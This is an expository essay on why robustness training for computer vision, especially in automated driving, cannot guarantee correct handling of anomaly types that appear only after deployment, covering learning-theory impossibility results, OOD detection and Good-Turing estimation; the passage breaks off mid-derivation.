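# Why robustness training cannot guarantee that vision systems withstand anomalies that first appear after deployment

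## Robustness training, anomalies and drift: the basic ideas

Robustness training means training a computer vision system on altered, attacked or anomalous images so that it handles such images correctly, or flags them, once it is in use. Developers of driving software, for example, add artificial rain and fog to pictures of dry streets. The training covers the kinds of problems its designers chose to include. It may not protect against kinds they left out or kinds that did not yet exist, which matters for any camera system that stays in service for years.

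*CARLA* (2017) describes the original version of CARLA, an open simulator of city driving. Driving programs train in clear daylight, clear sunset, daytime rain and the period just after rain, and meet other weathers only when researchers test them. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) describes a program whose vision network had learned from the training weathers alone. Under the test weathers, sunlight reflected off the ground, and the network classified the reflections as moving obstacles, even though its training had included simulated rain. The program therefore braked and kept braking until the time for the trip ran out.

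### What a test score covers

An image classifier is a function that takes an image $x$ and returns a label $y$, such as "pedestrian". It contains a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Developers collect labelled images and run them through the classifier in batches. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong each answer is, and an optimisation program shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The aim is a low average loss over the distribution $D$ that the images come from:

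$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

Nobody has access to $D$, so the program minimises the average over the collected sample instead. Developers hold back part of that sample and score the finished classifier on it. Because the held-back images also come from $D$, the score estimates how often the classifier will err on further images from $D$, but not on images from other sources. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that later inputs will come from the same source as the training data. Inputs that satisfy this assumption are in-distribution, and inputs from a source that the training data did not represent are out-of-distribution (OOD).

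Vision systems can perform much worse in conditions that differ from their training data. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors (programs that locate and label the things in a scene) on 12,424 street images from clear days, then tested them unchanged on fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Detection performance fell by as much as 62.90 percent, with the largest drop at night. The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so other differences between the two datasets may account for some of the drop. Ramakrishna and Luo (2022), in *ANTI-CARLA*, searched automatically for conditions that would make a driving program fail, including heavy rain and a blocked camera. They found a range of failures, even though the program had scored 100 percent on the CARLA benchmark.

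### Three kinds of anomaly and the right response to each

An anomaly is an input that differs from those the system normally receives. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) catalogues such inputs for cars, and its examples fall into three groups that call for different behaviour.

Some anomalies are damaged images of familiar things, caused by dead pixels after a camera has fallen, dirt on the windshield or glare from badly adjusted headlights. Damage that leaves the correct label the same, such as blur or noise, is called a corruption. A pedestrian behind a dirty windshield is still a pedestrian, so the system should return the usual label as long as enough of the pedestrian is visible. When too little is visible, it should flag the image and hand over control. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter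 from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, concerns an alleged failure to do this. The regulator is investigating nine crashes in reduced visibility and wants to know whether the company's driver-assistance system failed to detect that glare, fog or dust had degraded its view and to warn the driver in time.

Other anomalies are unfamiliar things, such as Breitenstein and colleagues' examples of a bear in a residential street and a person crossing with a rollator (a wheeled walking frame). If the classifier has no "bear" label, every label it can return is wrong, but an ordinary classifier still returns one, sometimes with high confidence. The system should instead flag the anomaly, then abstain or let a person take over.

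Lastly, familiar things can appear in an unfamiliar situation, as when a storm has blown a tree across the road. Labelling the tree correctly is of little use unless the system also stops or goes round it, and a system that recognises every object in the scene can still fail to do that.

What counts as anomalous depends on the system. Breitenstein and colleagues list a major traffic jam as an example, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that some BMW and Daimler systems drive autonomously only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues prefer to define a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero. By this definition, fog stops being a corner case as soon as someone adds foggy images to the training set. Under the wider definition above, fog remains an anomaly for a car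 that mostly drives in clear weather, but it becomes a known anomaly type. An anomaly type is known if the training represents it through real examples or simulation, and unknown otherwise.

### How robustness training works

The simplest method is data augmentation. A developer takes a labelled image, applies an alteration $c$ from a list $K$ (fog of random density, say), keeps the original label, and adds the result to the training set. Training then proceeds as before, and in effect minimises

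$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim K}\,[L(\theta, c(x), y)]$$

with the unaltered image as one member of $K$. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) the mixture for one training set was 40 percent original simulator images and 20 percent each of generated rain, fog and night. Variety within a type can matter as much as volume. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, worked with simulated fog and 270,000 images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data. Detectors trained on fog of mixed density with three quarters of the data did about as well as detectors trained on a single density with all of it. Hand-written alterations have limits even within their own type: according to *From Snow to Rain* (2026), they help on average but miss much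 of the natural variety of real snow or rain, and often fail when the corruption is severe.

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the worst one available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by fixing a set $S$ of permitted changes $\delta$, typically all those that alter no pixel value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The objective is then

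$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The attacking program computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any change that falls outside $S$ back into it, and repeats. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting image with its original label. Each round of training therefore uses attacks tailored to the network at that point.

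If the inner loss is close to zero on an image, no change in $S$ can fool the network on that image. This guarantee covers only changes in $S$. Thick fog or a cracked lens usually changes pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, and the training objective does not account for such changes. The guarantee is also hard to achieve. The attack is a search, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss isolated changes with a much higher loss. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified only 46 percent of images correctly under strong attack.

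A different approach leaves the labels alone and trains a detector on example anomalies. The developer collects or generates images that should trigger a flag, and trains a scoring function $s(x)$ to give high values to normal images and low values to the examples. The system then flags any input with $s(x) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the developer picks. A higher threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, note that a single threshold that separates the two groups perfectly is often unrealistic. Breitenstein and colleagues describe a variant in which a second network generates outliers close to the edge of the normal data, and the classifier learns to give them low confidence. (They also describe detectors that learn from normal images alone, which is not robustness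 training in the sense used here.) The detector learns a boundary between normal images and the particular anomalies in its examples, so an anomaly of another type can fall on either side of it.

### Distribution shift and drift

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or labels in training and those in use. It is called drift when it develops over time after deployment. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) distinguish three forms of drift in *Drift Happens*. In the notation used here, $P(X)$ is the distribution of images, $P(Y)$ is the distribution of labels, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that a given label is correct for a given image.

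- Covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. The images look different, but what they show has the same name as before. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) the example is a system that goes to work at night among the categories it learned by day.
- Label shift: $P(Y)$ changes. A street camera that learned in summer, when bicycles were everywhere, runs on into winter, when they are rare. Each bicycle looks as it did, but a classifier that resolves doubtful shapes in favour of "bicycle" now errs more often.
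- Concept drift: $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so that the same image calls for a different label. A city bans electric scooters from its pavements, and a photograph that an enforcement system should have labelled "permitted" in spring is a "violation" by autumn.

In practice, the forms of drift tend to occur together. Yang and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" for the appearance of a new class of object, like the bear, whose label had probability zero in training. Holzinger and Colletti also point out that a model can score well on held-back images from the training period but fail on later data, because the held-back images are as old as the training images. Image collections ordered by date can be used to study how drift leads to new anomalies in real photographs.

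### Missing from the training set, or not yet in existence

An anomaly type can be unknown for two reasons. The first is that it already existed but nobody put it into the training set, as with many faults inside the camera. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that public datasets of adverse driving conditions concentrate on weather and largely neglect hardware, calibration and software faults. Developers can close gaps of this kind by thinking of the missing anomalies and producing examples of them. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, wrote software that generates the images a failing camera would produce. Possenti and colleagues now offer 41 simulated camera faults, which a developer can already add to the list $K$.

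The type of anomaly may also not have existed until after training ended. In May 2025, the photography site PetaPixel reported on a phone owner who had filmed the roof of a new Volvo (*Lidar Lasers on Volvo SUV Fries Smartphone Camera Sensor*, 2025). The car's lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with infrared laser beams, permanently damaged pixels in the phone's telephoto camera, and coloured specks appeared across the picture. If a vision model's training ended before cars with such lasers were on the road, its developers could not have found an example by collecting more street images. The danger to other vehicles is uncertain. Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, says cameras on other cars are safe because they lack telephoto optics, but Possenti and colleagues list pixel damage from lidar lasers among the hardware faults of vehicle cameras.

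The two cases are alike for the model because neither affected its parameters, but they differ in how they can be remedied. A larger budget before deployment can reduce the number of omitted types, but it cannot supply examples of damage that no technology yet causes. A designer might still guess at the effect of such damage and simulate it.

### What success on known types can show

Let $R_k$ be a system's error rate on a known anomaly type $k$, and $R_u$ its error rate on an unknown type $u$. Robustness training, when it works, makes $R_k$ small for every known type. What can we conclude from that about $R_u$?

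Much published evidence does not address this, because the test types were already known. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions that did not occur in training, but not all studies meet that condition. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) counted 18 studies that included corruptions in training, and in 10 of them the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones. A good result in such a study measures $R_k$.

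Anomalies also differ in how new they are. A test can use a more severe version of a known fault, a known fault in a new shape, a new combination of faults, or a new kind of fault. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) trains a driving system on a set of simulated faults and tests it with severities and blocked areas that training did not include. The paper states that such tests do not show that a system can detect out-of-distribution inputs in general in the real world. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of corrupted driving videos, applies one corruption per clip, and its documentation notes that real conditions often combine several, such as rain with an obstructed lens.

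The claim that robustness training gives no guarantee about $R_u$ is easy to confuse with the claim that it gives no benefit. "No guarantee" means that, without a further assumption that ties $u$ to the known types, low error on those types puts no upper limit on $R_u$, which could be as high as for a system with no robustness training, or higher. "No benefit" means that robustness training does not lower $R_u$, which does not follow from the first claim. A developer deciding whether to add foggy images needs to know about the benefit, while an operator who wants to run the system without a fallback needs an upper limit on $R_u$.

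Adversarial training can change a model's robustness outside $S$, even though its guarantee covers only $S$. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on adversarial noise also improved accuracy on common corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C test set of artificially corrupted photographs, likewise found that one defence against adversarial attacks substantially improved robustness to ordinary image perturbations. Neither improvement was part of the training objective. However, Gupta and Passerone cite a study in which adversarial training lowered robustness on some out-of-distribution datasets.

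## What learning theory can and cannot guarantee about unseen anomalies

Experiments can show that robustness carried over to particular anomaly types left out of training, but a guarantee must also cover types that nobody has tested, so it needs a mathematical argument. Proofs in learning theory, the study of what a program can infer from examples, show that training data alone cannot support such a guarantee. Learning theory also identifies extra assumptions that would be enough.

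### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a road authority introduces a new sign, a purple triangle, two years after a car's vision system was trained. In world A the triangle means that a lane is open, and in world B it means that the lane is closed. No training image shows the sign, so the training images and their labels are the same in both worlds, and the training program produces the same network. The network therefore gives the same answer for a purple triangle in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

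More formally, let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the correct labellings in two worlds that agree on every training image and disagree on every image of the unknown type $u$. On each image of type $u$, a classifier $h$ can match at most one of them. Its error rates on that type therefore satisfy

$$R_u^A(h) + R_u^B(h) \ge 1,$$

and at least one of the two is 50 percent or more. Guessing at random does not help, because the inequality then holds for the average error rates. More training on known types does not help either, since every image it adds has the same label in both worlds. (The system could avoid the mistake by abstaining, but then it must recognise the sign as unfamiliar, a problem with its own theory, set out below.)

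An assumption from outside the data can break the tie. Someone who knows that the authority uses triangles only for warnings can rule out world A. For many corruptions the tie is easy to break, because a pedestrian surrounded by an unusual kind of smoke is still a pedestrian. But a dark blotch in an image of a road could be a new form of sensor damage, with the road itself empty, or an unfamiliar object lying on the road, and these call for different responses. The argument applies when both worlds are real possibilities.

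*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a result called "support mismatch impossibility". The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the support after deployment extends beyond the training support, no learner that sees only data from the training distribution can guarantee low error on both of two possible target problems.

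*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that almost any collection of candidate rules contains two that a training set may be unable to distinguish. Take three rules that sort images into two classes. Because there are only two labels, at least two of the rules must agree on any given image. If the number of possible images is infinite, some pair of rules must therefore agree on infinitely many of them. A training set of any size can come entirely from those images, and a learner then cannot tell which of the two rules is correct. So for any collection of more than two rules and any number of training images, the possible inputs can be divided into training and test inputs in a way that makes every learner fail for at least one rule. The problem remains even if a small error rate is allowed. However, this division is a worst case, and the theorem does not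 imply that the change from clear weather to snow resembles it.

The theorem assumes infinitely many inputs, so it does not strictly apply to a digital camera, which can produce only finitely many images. This exception is of no practical use, because the guarantee for a finite set comes from showing the learner every possible input. Even at the small size of CIFAR-10 photographs, 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, the number of possible images has 7,399 digits.

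Yang, Li and colleagues also examine random training images, which is closer to how data augmentation works. If the training distribution gives every input positive probability and there are finitely many candidate rules, a large enough sample reduces the error on any test distribution. But if it leaves some inputs out, learning can fail even with endlessly varied training images. For example, a fog simulator with random density can generate new images indefinitely, but none of them will show a purple triangle. More varied images help only if the remaining candidate rules disagree on some of them.

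### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that all classifiers have the same average accuracy on unseen images if every possible labeling of those images is weighted equally. Suppose four images are absent from the training set and each has one of two labels, which gives 16 possible labelings. Whatever answers a classifier gives, it gets all four right under one labeling, three right under four, two right under six, one right under four, and none right under one. It averages two out of four, the same as a coin toss, no matter how well it was trained.

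Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, analysed this "off-training-set error", the error on inputs absent from the training set. Cross-validation chooses whichever algorithm scores best on held-back data. Wolpert compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the worst, and found that, loosely speaking, each does better than the other on equally many possible targets. Even together, a low training error, a simple model and a large training set do not imply that off-training-set error is probably low. An earlier paper by Wolpert, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, concludes that anyone who fits a model to data and then uses it elsewhere implicitly relies on an assumption about the physical universe.

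A common objection to the theorem is that it averages over all labellings as if they were equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption already implies that the training labels carry no evidence about any other label. The coin-toss result follows from that assumption, which few people believe. This is a good objection to the theorem as a description of real learning problems, but it does not affect the two-worlds argument, which needs only two plausible labellings and no average.

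### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error under distribution shift. Let $R_{\text{train}}(h)$ be the error rate of classifier $h$ on the distribution that supplied the training images, and $R_{\text{use}}(h)$ its error rate on the distribution it meets in use. For two-class problems,

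$$R_{\text{use}}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda .$$

The divergence $d$ measures how differently the two distributions look to the set $H$ of classifiers that the developer is choosing from. For any two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ in $H$, one can ask how often they disagree on training images and how often they disagree on images in use. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies:

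$$d = 2\max_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_{\text{use}}[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{\text{train}}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\big| .$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. In use, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_{\text{use}}(h)$ is at most $R_{\text{use}}(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in use. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training images by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. On training images, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $R_{\text{train}}(h) + R_{\text{train}}(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

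Robustness training acts mainly on the first term. When a developer adds foggy images, fog becomes part of the training distribution, and the network's error on that wider distribution falls as it learns. If the system will encounter fog after deployment, the added images also lower $d$ by bringing the training distribution closer to the one in use. If it will encounter an unknown type of anomaly, the foggy images could raise or lower $d$, and the developer cannot find out which.

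An operator can estimate $d$ without labels, by training a second classifier to tell training images from images in use: the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. But this takes a sample from the conditions in use. With $m$ unlabelled images from each source, the bound acquires an extra term for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails and $v$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. Before an anomaly type has appeared, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no limit at all. It is also very loose when data are plentiful. With a million images from each source, a VC dimension of only 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, this term alone comes to about 0.68, or 68 percentage points of error.

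The joint error is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the correct labels after deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as a term that cannot be estimated. It can also grow while the images stay the same, as in the earlier example of a city that bans scooters from its pavements. If photographs of scooters on pavements make up 5 percent of the images both before and after the ban, every classifier gets each of them wrong in one period or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 5 percent. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is zero, and an operator who compares only the images will see no warning.

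### What better training on known types leaves untouched

Consider a system that errs on 4 percent of familiar inputs, including all known anomaly types, and suppose that a share $\pi$ of 10 percent of its inputs belong to an unknown type. Its overall error rate is

$$R = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{known}} + \pi R_u = 0.9\times 4\% + 10\%\times R_u .$$

Without an assumption about $R_u$, the result can range from 3.6 percent, if the system handles every unknown input correctly, to $3.6\% + 10\% = 13.6\%$, if it handles none correctly.

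Halving the error on familiar inputs lowers the worst case to 11.8 percent, and eliminating it still leaves a worst case of 10 percent. If the correct answers for every input of the unknown type differ between two plausible worlds, the system's error rate on that type is at least 50 percent in one of them. With the original error on familiar inputs, its overall error in that world is at least 8.6 percent.

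The Ben-David bound gives nearly the same result. When 90 percent of the inputs in use come from the training distribution and 10 percent from somewhere else, no disagreement rate can change by more than 10 percentage points, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is at most 10 percent and the bound is at most 14 percent plus $\lambda$. Yang, Li and colleagues derive a version for a learner that makes no mistakes on the inputs it has seen. Its error in use cannot exceed the total probability of the inputs it has not seen. This guarantee covers unseen inputs without assuming anything about what they look like. It is only as good as the operator's knowledge of $\pi$, so methods for estimating the share or number of unseen types matter. If $\pi$ were 1 percent, the worst-case error in the example would be just under 5 percent.

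### Guarantees inside a chosen set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation makes protection against shift part of the training objective. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, usually all those within some distance $\rho$ of the training distribution (a "ball" of radius $\rho$), and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta,x,y)] .$$

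If the trained model's worst average loss on any distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ is 0.2, that limit holds even for the many distributions in $\mathcal{U}$ that supplied no training images. It does not limit the model's average loss on distributions outside $\mathcal{U}$.

The choice of distance determines which shifts the ball contains. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same inputs. It is infinite whenever the new distribution can produce inputs that the training distribution cannot. A ball of any finite radius therefore contains new proportions of familiar images, such as more fog or fewer bicycles, but no new type of image.

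A ball defined by the Wasserstein distance can include distributions with new images. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If 10 percent of the images change by an average distance $t$, the Wasserstein distance is at most $0.1t$, so a ball of radius $\rho$ contains the shifted distribution whenever $t \le 10\rho$. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues formulated it corresponds to a stricter variant, in which each image may move by at most $\varepsilon$.

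A simpler method minimises the highest error rate among the known anomaly types. If the trained system errs on 3 percent of rainy images, 5 percent of foggy images and 8 percent of night images, its error rate on any mixture of those three sets is at most 8 percent. Images of wildfire smoke are not such a mixture, so the limit does not apply to them.

A developer can enlarge the ball to cover more anomalies. The model must then handle many distributions that will never occur, which often reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. Data on known types of anomaly cannot show how large the ball must be to include an unknown one.

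### Detecting the unfamiliar instead of classifying it

The 10 percent in the worked example would do less harm if the system could recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand over control. It would only have to detect that a purple triangle was new, without working out what it means. OOD detection faces an obstacle similar to the one in classification, even though it seems like an easier task.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors that learn from normal images only. Detection is learnable, in the paper's sense, if a single algorithm, given more and more normal images, approaches the best achievable error for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration. If the developer places no restriction on those pairs, detection is not learnable for any set of detectors worth considering, because the two distributions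 can overlap. A grey shape in fog might be a familiar car or a new kind of vehicle, and whether the system should flag it depends on how common new vehicles are. The training images contain no anomalies, so they provide no information about how common new vehicles are.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when no image could come from both sources. The result holds under mild conditions for detectors with a finite VC dimension, which neural networks of fixed size generally have. For the fully connected networks they consider, detection in this case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Camera images meet that condition, but this helps little because the number of possible images is enormous even at the small size used in CIFAR-10.

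A simpler result in *GradPCA* (2025) is that, for any detector and any fixed normal distribution, some anomalous distribution reduces the detector to random guessing or worse. This is because the anomalies could all fall among the images that the detector accepts.

### When detection becomes learnable

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask how much structure detection requires. They define a detector's risk as its error rate when a share $\pi$ of the inputs are anomalies, counting both false alarms and missed anomalies.

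Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when the possible worlds are varied enough that, for some sets of images as large as one likes, any division into normal and anomalous could be the true one. The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Take 300 images and let chance decide which 200 are normal and which 100 are anomalies. The detector trains on 100 random draws from the normal images, so it sees at most 100 different ones. At least 200 images remain, of which 100 are anomalies and the others normal, and nothing in the training data tells them apart. A detector that accepts all the remaining images misses every anomaly, for a risk of $\pi$. A detector that flags them all raises a false alarm on at least half the normal inputs, for a risk of at least $(1-\pi)/2$. No cleverer policy beats the better of these two on average, so no detector can promise a risk below

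$$\min\{\pi,\ (1-\pi)/2\}$$

in every world. When anomalies make up a third of inputs or less, this minimum is simply $\pi$, which is the risk of having no detector. In the worked example, with $\pi$ at 10 percent, no algorithm could guarantee an improvement on accepting everything.

Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions and distinguish two kinds of success. Detection is uniformly learnable if a number of training images fixed in advance is enough in every world under consideration, so a developer could plan for that number. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm always stops eventually and is then probably accurate, but the number of images it needs depends on which world it is in. The developer can then start collecting images without knowing whether the algorithm will need a thousand or a trillion.

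| Assumption about normal and anomalous inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs fit in a region of known size; otherwise not in general |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs fit in a region of known size; otherwise not in general |
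| They do not overlap, and the normal inputs form a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the normal inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even in a region of known size |

The result in the first row is stronger than that of Fang and colleagues because it holds for both kinds of learnability and for detectors of any complexity. It holds because any finite sample of normal images fits infinitely many worlds, and an image that is normal in one of them is an anomaly in another. To catch the anomalies in all these worlds, a detector has to reject almost every image outside the sample. The proof also refuted a conjecture from the 2022 conference version of Fang and colleagues' work that detection without overlap is learnable whenever the set of detectors is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

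This problem disappears if every anomaly lies further than a distance $g$ from every normal image, because the detector can then accept everything within $g$ of a training image without ever accepting an anomaly. At first it raises many false alarms, but each new training image extends the accepted region, which eventually covers nearly all normal inputs. If the normal inputs fit in a region of known size, a finite number of neighbourhoods of radius $g$ covers them, which makes an advance budget possible.

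The budget can still be impractically large. Suppose the region is a cube and each neighbourhood covers a tenth of its width. Covering the region takes 100 neighbourhoods in two dimensions but $10^{20}$ in 20 dimensions, and images have thousands of dimensions or more. The method is realistic only if normal images occupy a small part of that space.

Smoothness has an effect similar to a gap. If the density of anomalies is zero at every normal image and can rise only gradually, then few anomalies can lie close to normal images. Convexity means that every blend of two normal inputs is also normal, so a detector can safely accept every blend of its training images, but it may still reject most other normal inputs. If the normal inputs lie almost entirely on the edge of a disc, for example, blends of any finite number of them miss nearly all the rest of the edge. Requiring the normal inputs to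 have a density rules this out, because the edge then has zero probability. Convexity also describes photographs poorly, since the average of two street scenes is a double exposure rather than a normal street scene.

These results concern detectors that learn from normal images alone. Adding example anomalies to the training data rules out the possibility that those examples count as normal, but it doesn't settle whether other types do. The obstacle therefore remains for unknown types, even if trained detectors perform well in experiments.

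### How far the worst cases apply to real images

All these impossibility results show that for every learner there is some world in which it fails, but none implies that such worlds are common. Anomalies caused by weather are not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, as an attacker's inputs are. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and test collections have favourable properties, and they expect a theory of average cases to give better results.

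There is good evidence that real images have structure a learner can use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data hardly ever has a short program: at most one random string in 512 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself. A trained image classifier can be used to compress the labels of a dataset, because anyone who has the classifier and the images needs only a little more information to reconstruct the labels. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 labels this way and rejected, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that they were random. They also found that neural networks prefer simple patterns, even on data very different from what the networks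 were designed for.

This undermines the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem. It also suggests choosing between two worlds by betting on the simpler one. A rule under which pedestrians remain pedestrians in every kind of smoke is simpler than one with an exception for purple smoke, so there is some reason to expect a learner that favours simple rules to generalise correctly.

But a preference for simplicity does not always single out one rule. Suppose that every stop sign in a training set is both red and octagonal, and that no other sign is either. The rules "red sign" and "octagonal sign" are about equally simple and fit the training images equally well, but they give different answers for a stop sign that the sun has bleached white. Yang, Li and colleagues prove more generally that, even when the candidate rules and a measure of their complexity are fixed, changing which inputs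 come first can make the number of examples needed to identify the right rule grow arbitrarily fast. Goldblum and colleagues' argument concerns learning problems on which a learner generalises badly, which they distinguish from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails.

The structure of images also helps more with some anomalies than with others. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable, with a suitable set of detectors, when anomalies differ clearly from normal images in both content and style. Whether it is learnable when the two are similar is an open question. On this evidence, a developer has reason to expect that a detector can learn to flag a covered lens, but less reason to expect that it can learn to flag a new model of delivery robot that resembles a pushchair.

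A developer could also put a probability on such expectations. If the system in the worked example has an average error rate of 20 percent on unknown types, it would err on $3.6\% + 2\% = 5.6\%$ of inputs, far below the worst case. That forecast may be sensible, but it relies on the unknown types resembling those used to estimate the 20 percent figure, and types that existed at the time of measurement may be a biased sample of those that appear later.

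### Which assumptions an operator can check

The assumption that all inputs fit in a region of known size holds automatically for images from a given camera, even under drift, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

An operator can estimate $R_{\text{train}}$ before deployment from held-back labelled images, and $d$ after deployment from unlabelled ones. The estimate of $d$ will reveal a change that affects many images, such as the arrival of winter, but rare anomalies barely affect it. A new type that makes up 0.1 percent of inputs can raise $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ by at most 0.001, far less than the sampling error of 0.68 calculated above. An anomaly this rare hardly changes the average error, but it may matter a great deal for accidents, because a camera that records many images a second will soon record many examples of it. Checking $\lambda$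 requires recent, correct labels for images in use, since a change in the rules can suddenly make old labels wrong.

Data can refute the assumption that a gap separates normal from anomalous inputs, but can never confirm it. The operator can measure how close labelled anomalies come to normal images, but the next type may come closer. Adversarial attacks already refute any assumption of a wide gap in pixel distance, because they change each pixel very little. Developers often measure distance in a network's internal representation instead, where familiar classes tend to lie well apart. But the network learned that representation from known types, and it may place a new type in the same region as an old one.

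Drift can close the gap between normal images and anomalies from either side. Anomalies can become more similar to normal images, as when vans begin to carry life-size photographs of cyclists. Normal images can also become more varied as new car models and road layouts become common. A detector that accepts only images similar to its old training images will then raise more and more false alarms.

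A guarantee from distributionally robust optimisation can expire in the same way. If the input distribution drifts steadily in one direction by a twelfth of the ball's radius each month, it leaves the ball after a year, and the limit on the loss no longer applies. An operator who regularly compares new images with the training set might detect this drift before then. A change in the correct labels can also move the distribution outside the ball, but an operator can detect that only if someone keeps labelling new images.

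## Estimating how many anomalies have not yet been seen

The worst-case error in the previous section depended on $\pi$, the share of inputs that belong to an unknown anomaly type. A log of past anomalies contains indirect evidence about the types that have not yet appeared, which an operator cannot count directly. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many butterfly species a collector has yet to catch.

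### The Good-Turing estimate

The best-known method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who used it to break German ciphers during the Second World War. Suppose an operator logs $n$ anomalies and sorts them into types, and $f_1$ of those types appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next anomaly belongs to a new type is

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If the log holds 400 anomalies and 60 of them are each the only one of their type, the estimate is 60/400, or 15 percent. Even if the developer fixes every logged type perfectly, about 15 percent of the next anomalies will be of types the training did not cover. If anomalies make up 2 percent of all inputs, $\pi$ is 0.3 percent.

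To see why types seen once matter so much, take one anomaly out of the log at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new only if no other entry shared its type, which is true of 60 entries out of 400. Algebra gives the same result. A type with probability $p_k$ appears exactly once among $n$ anomalies with probability $n p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

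$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1},$$

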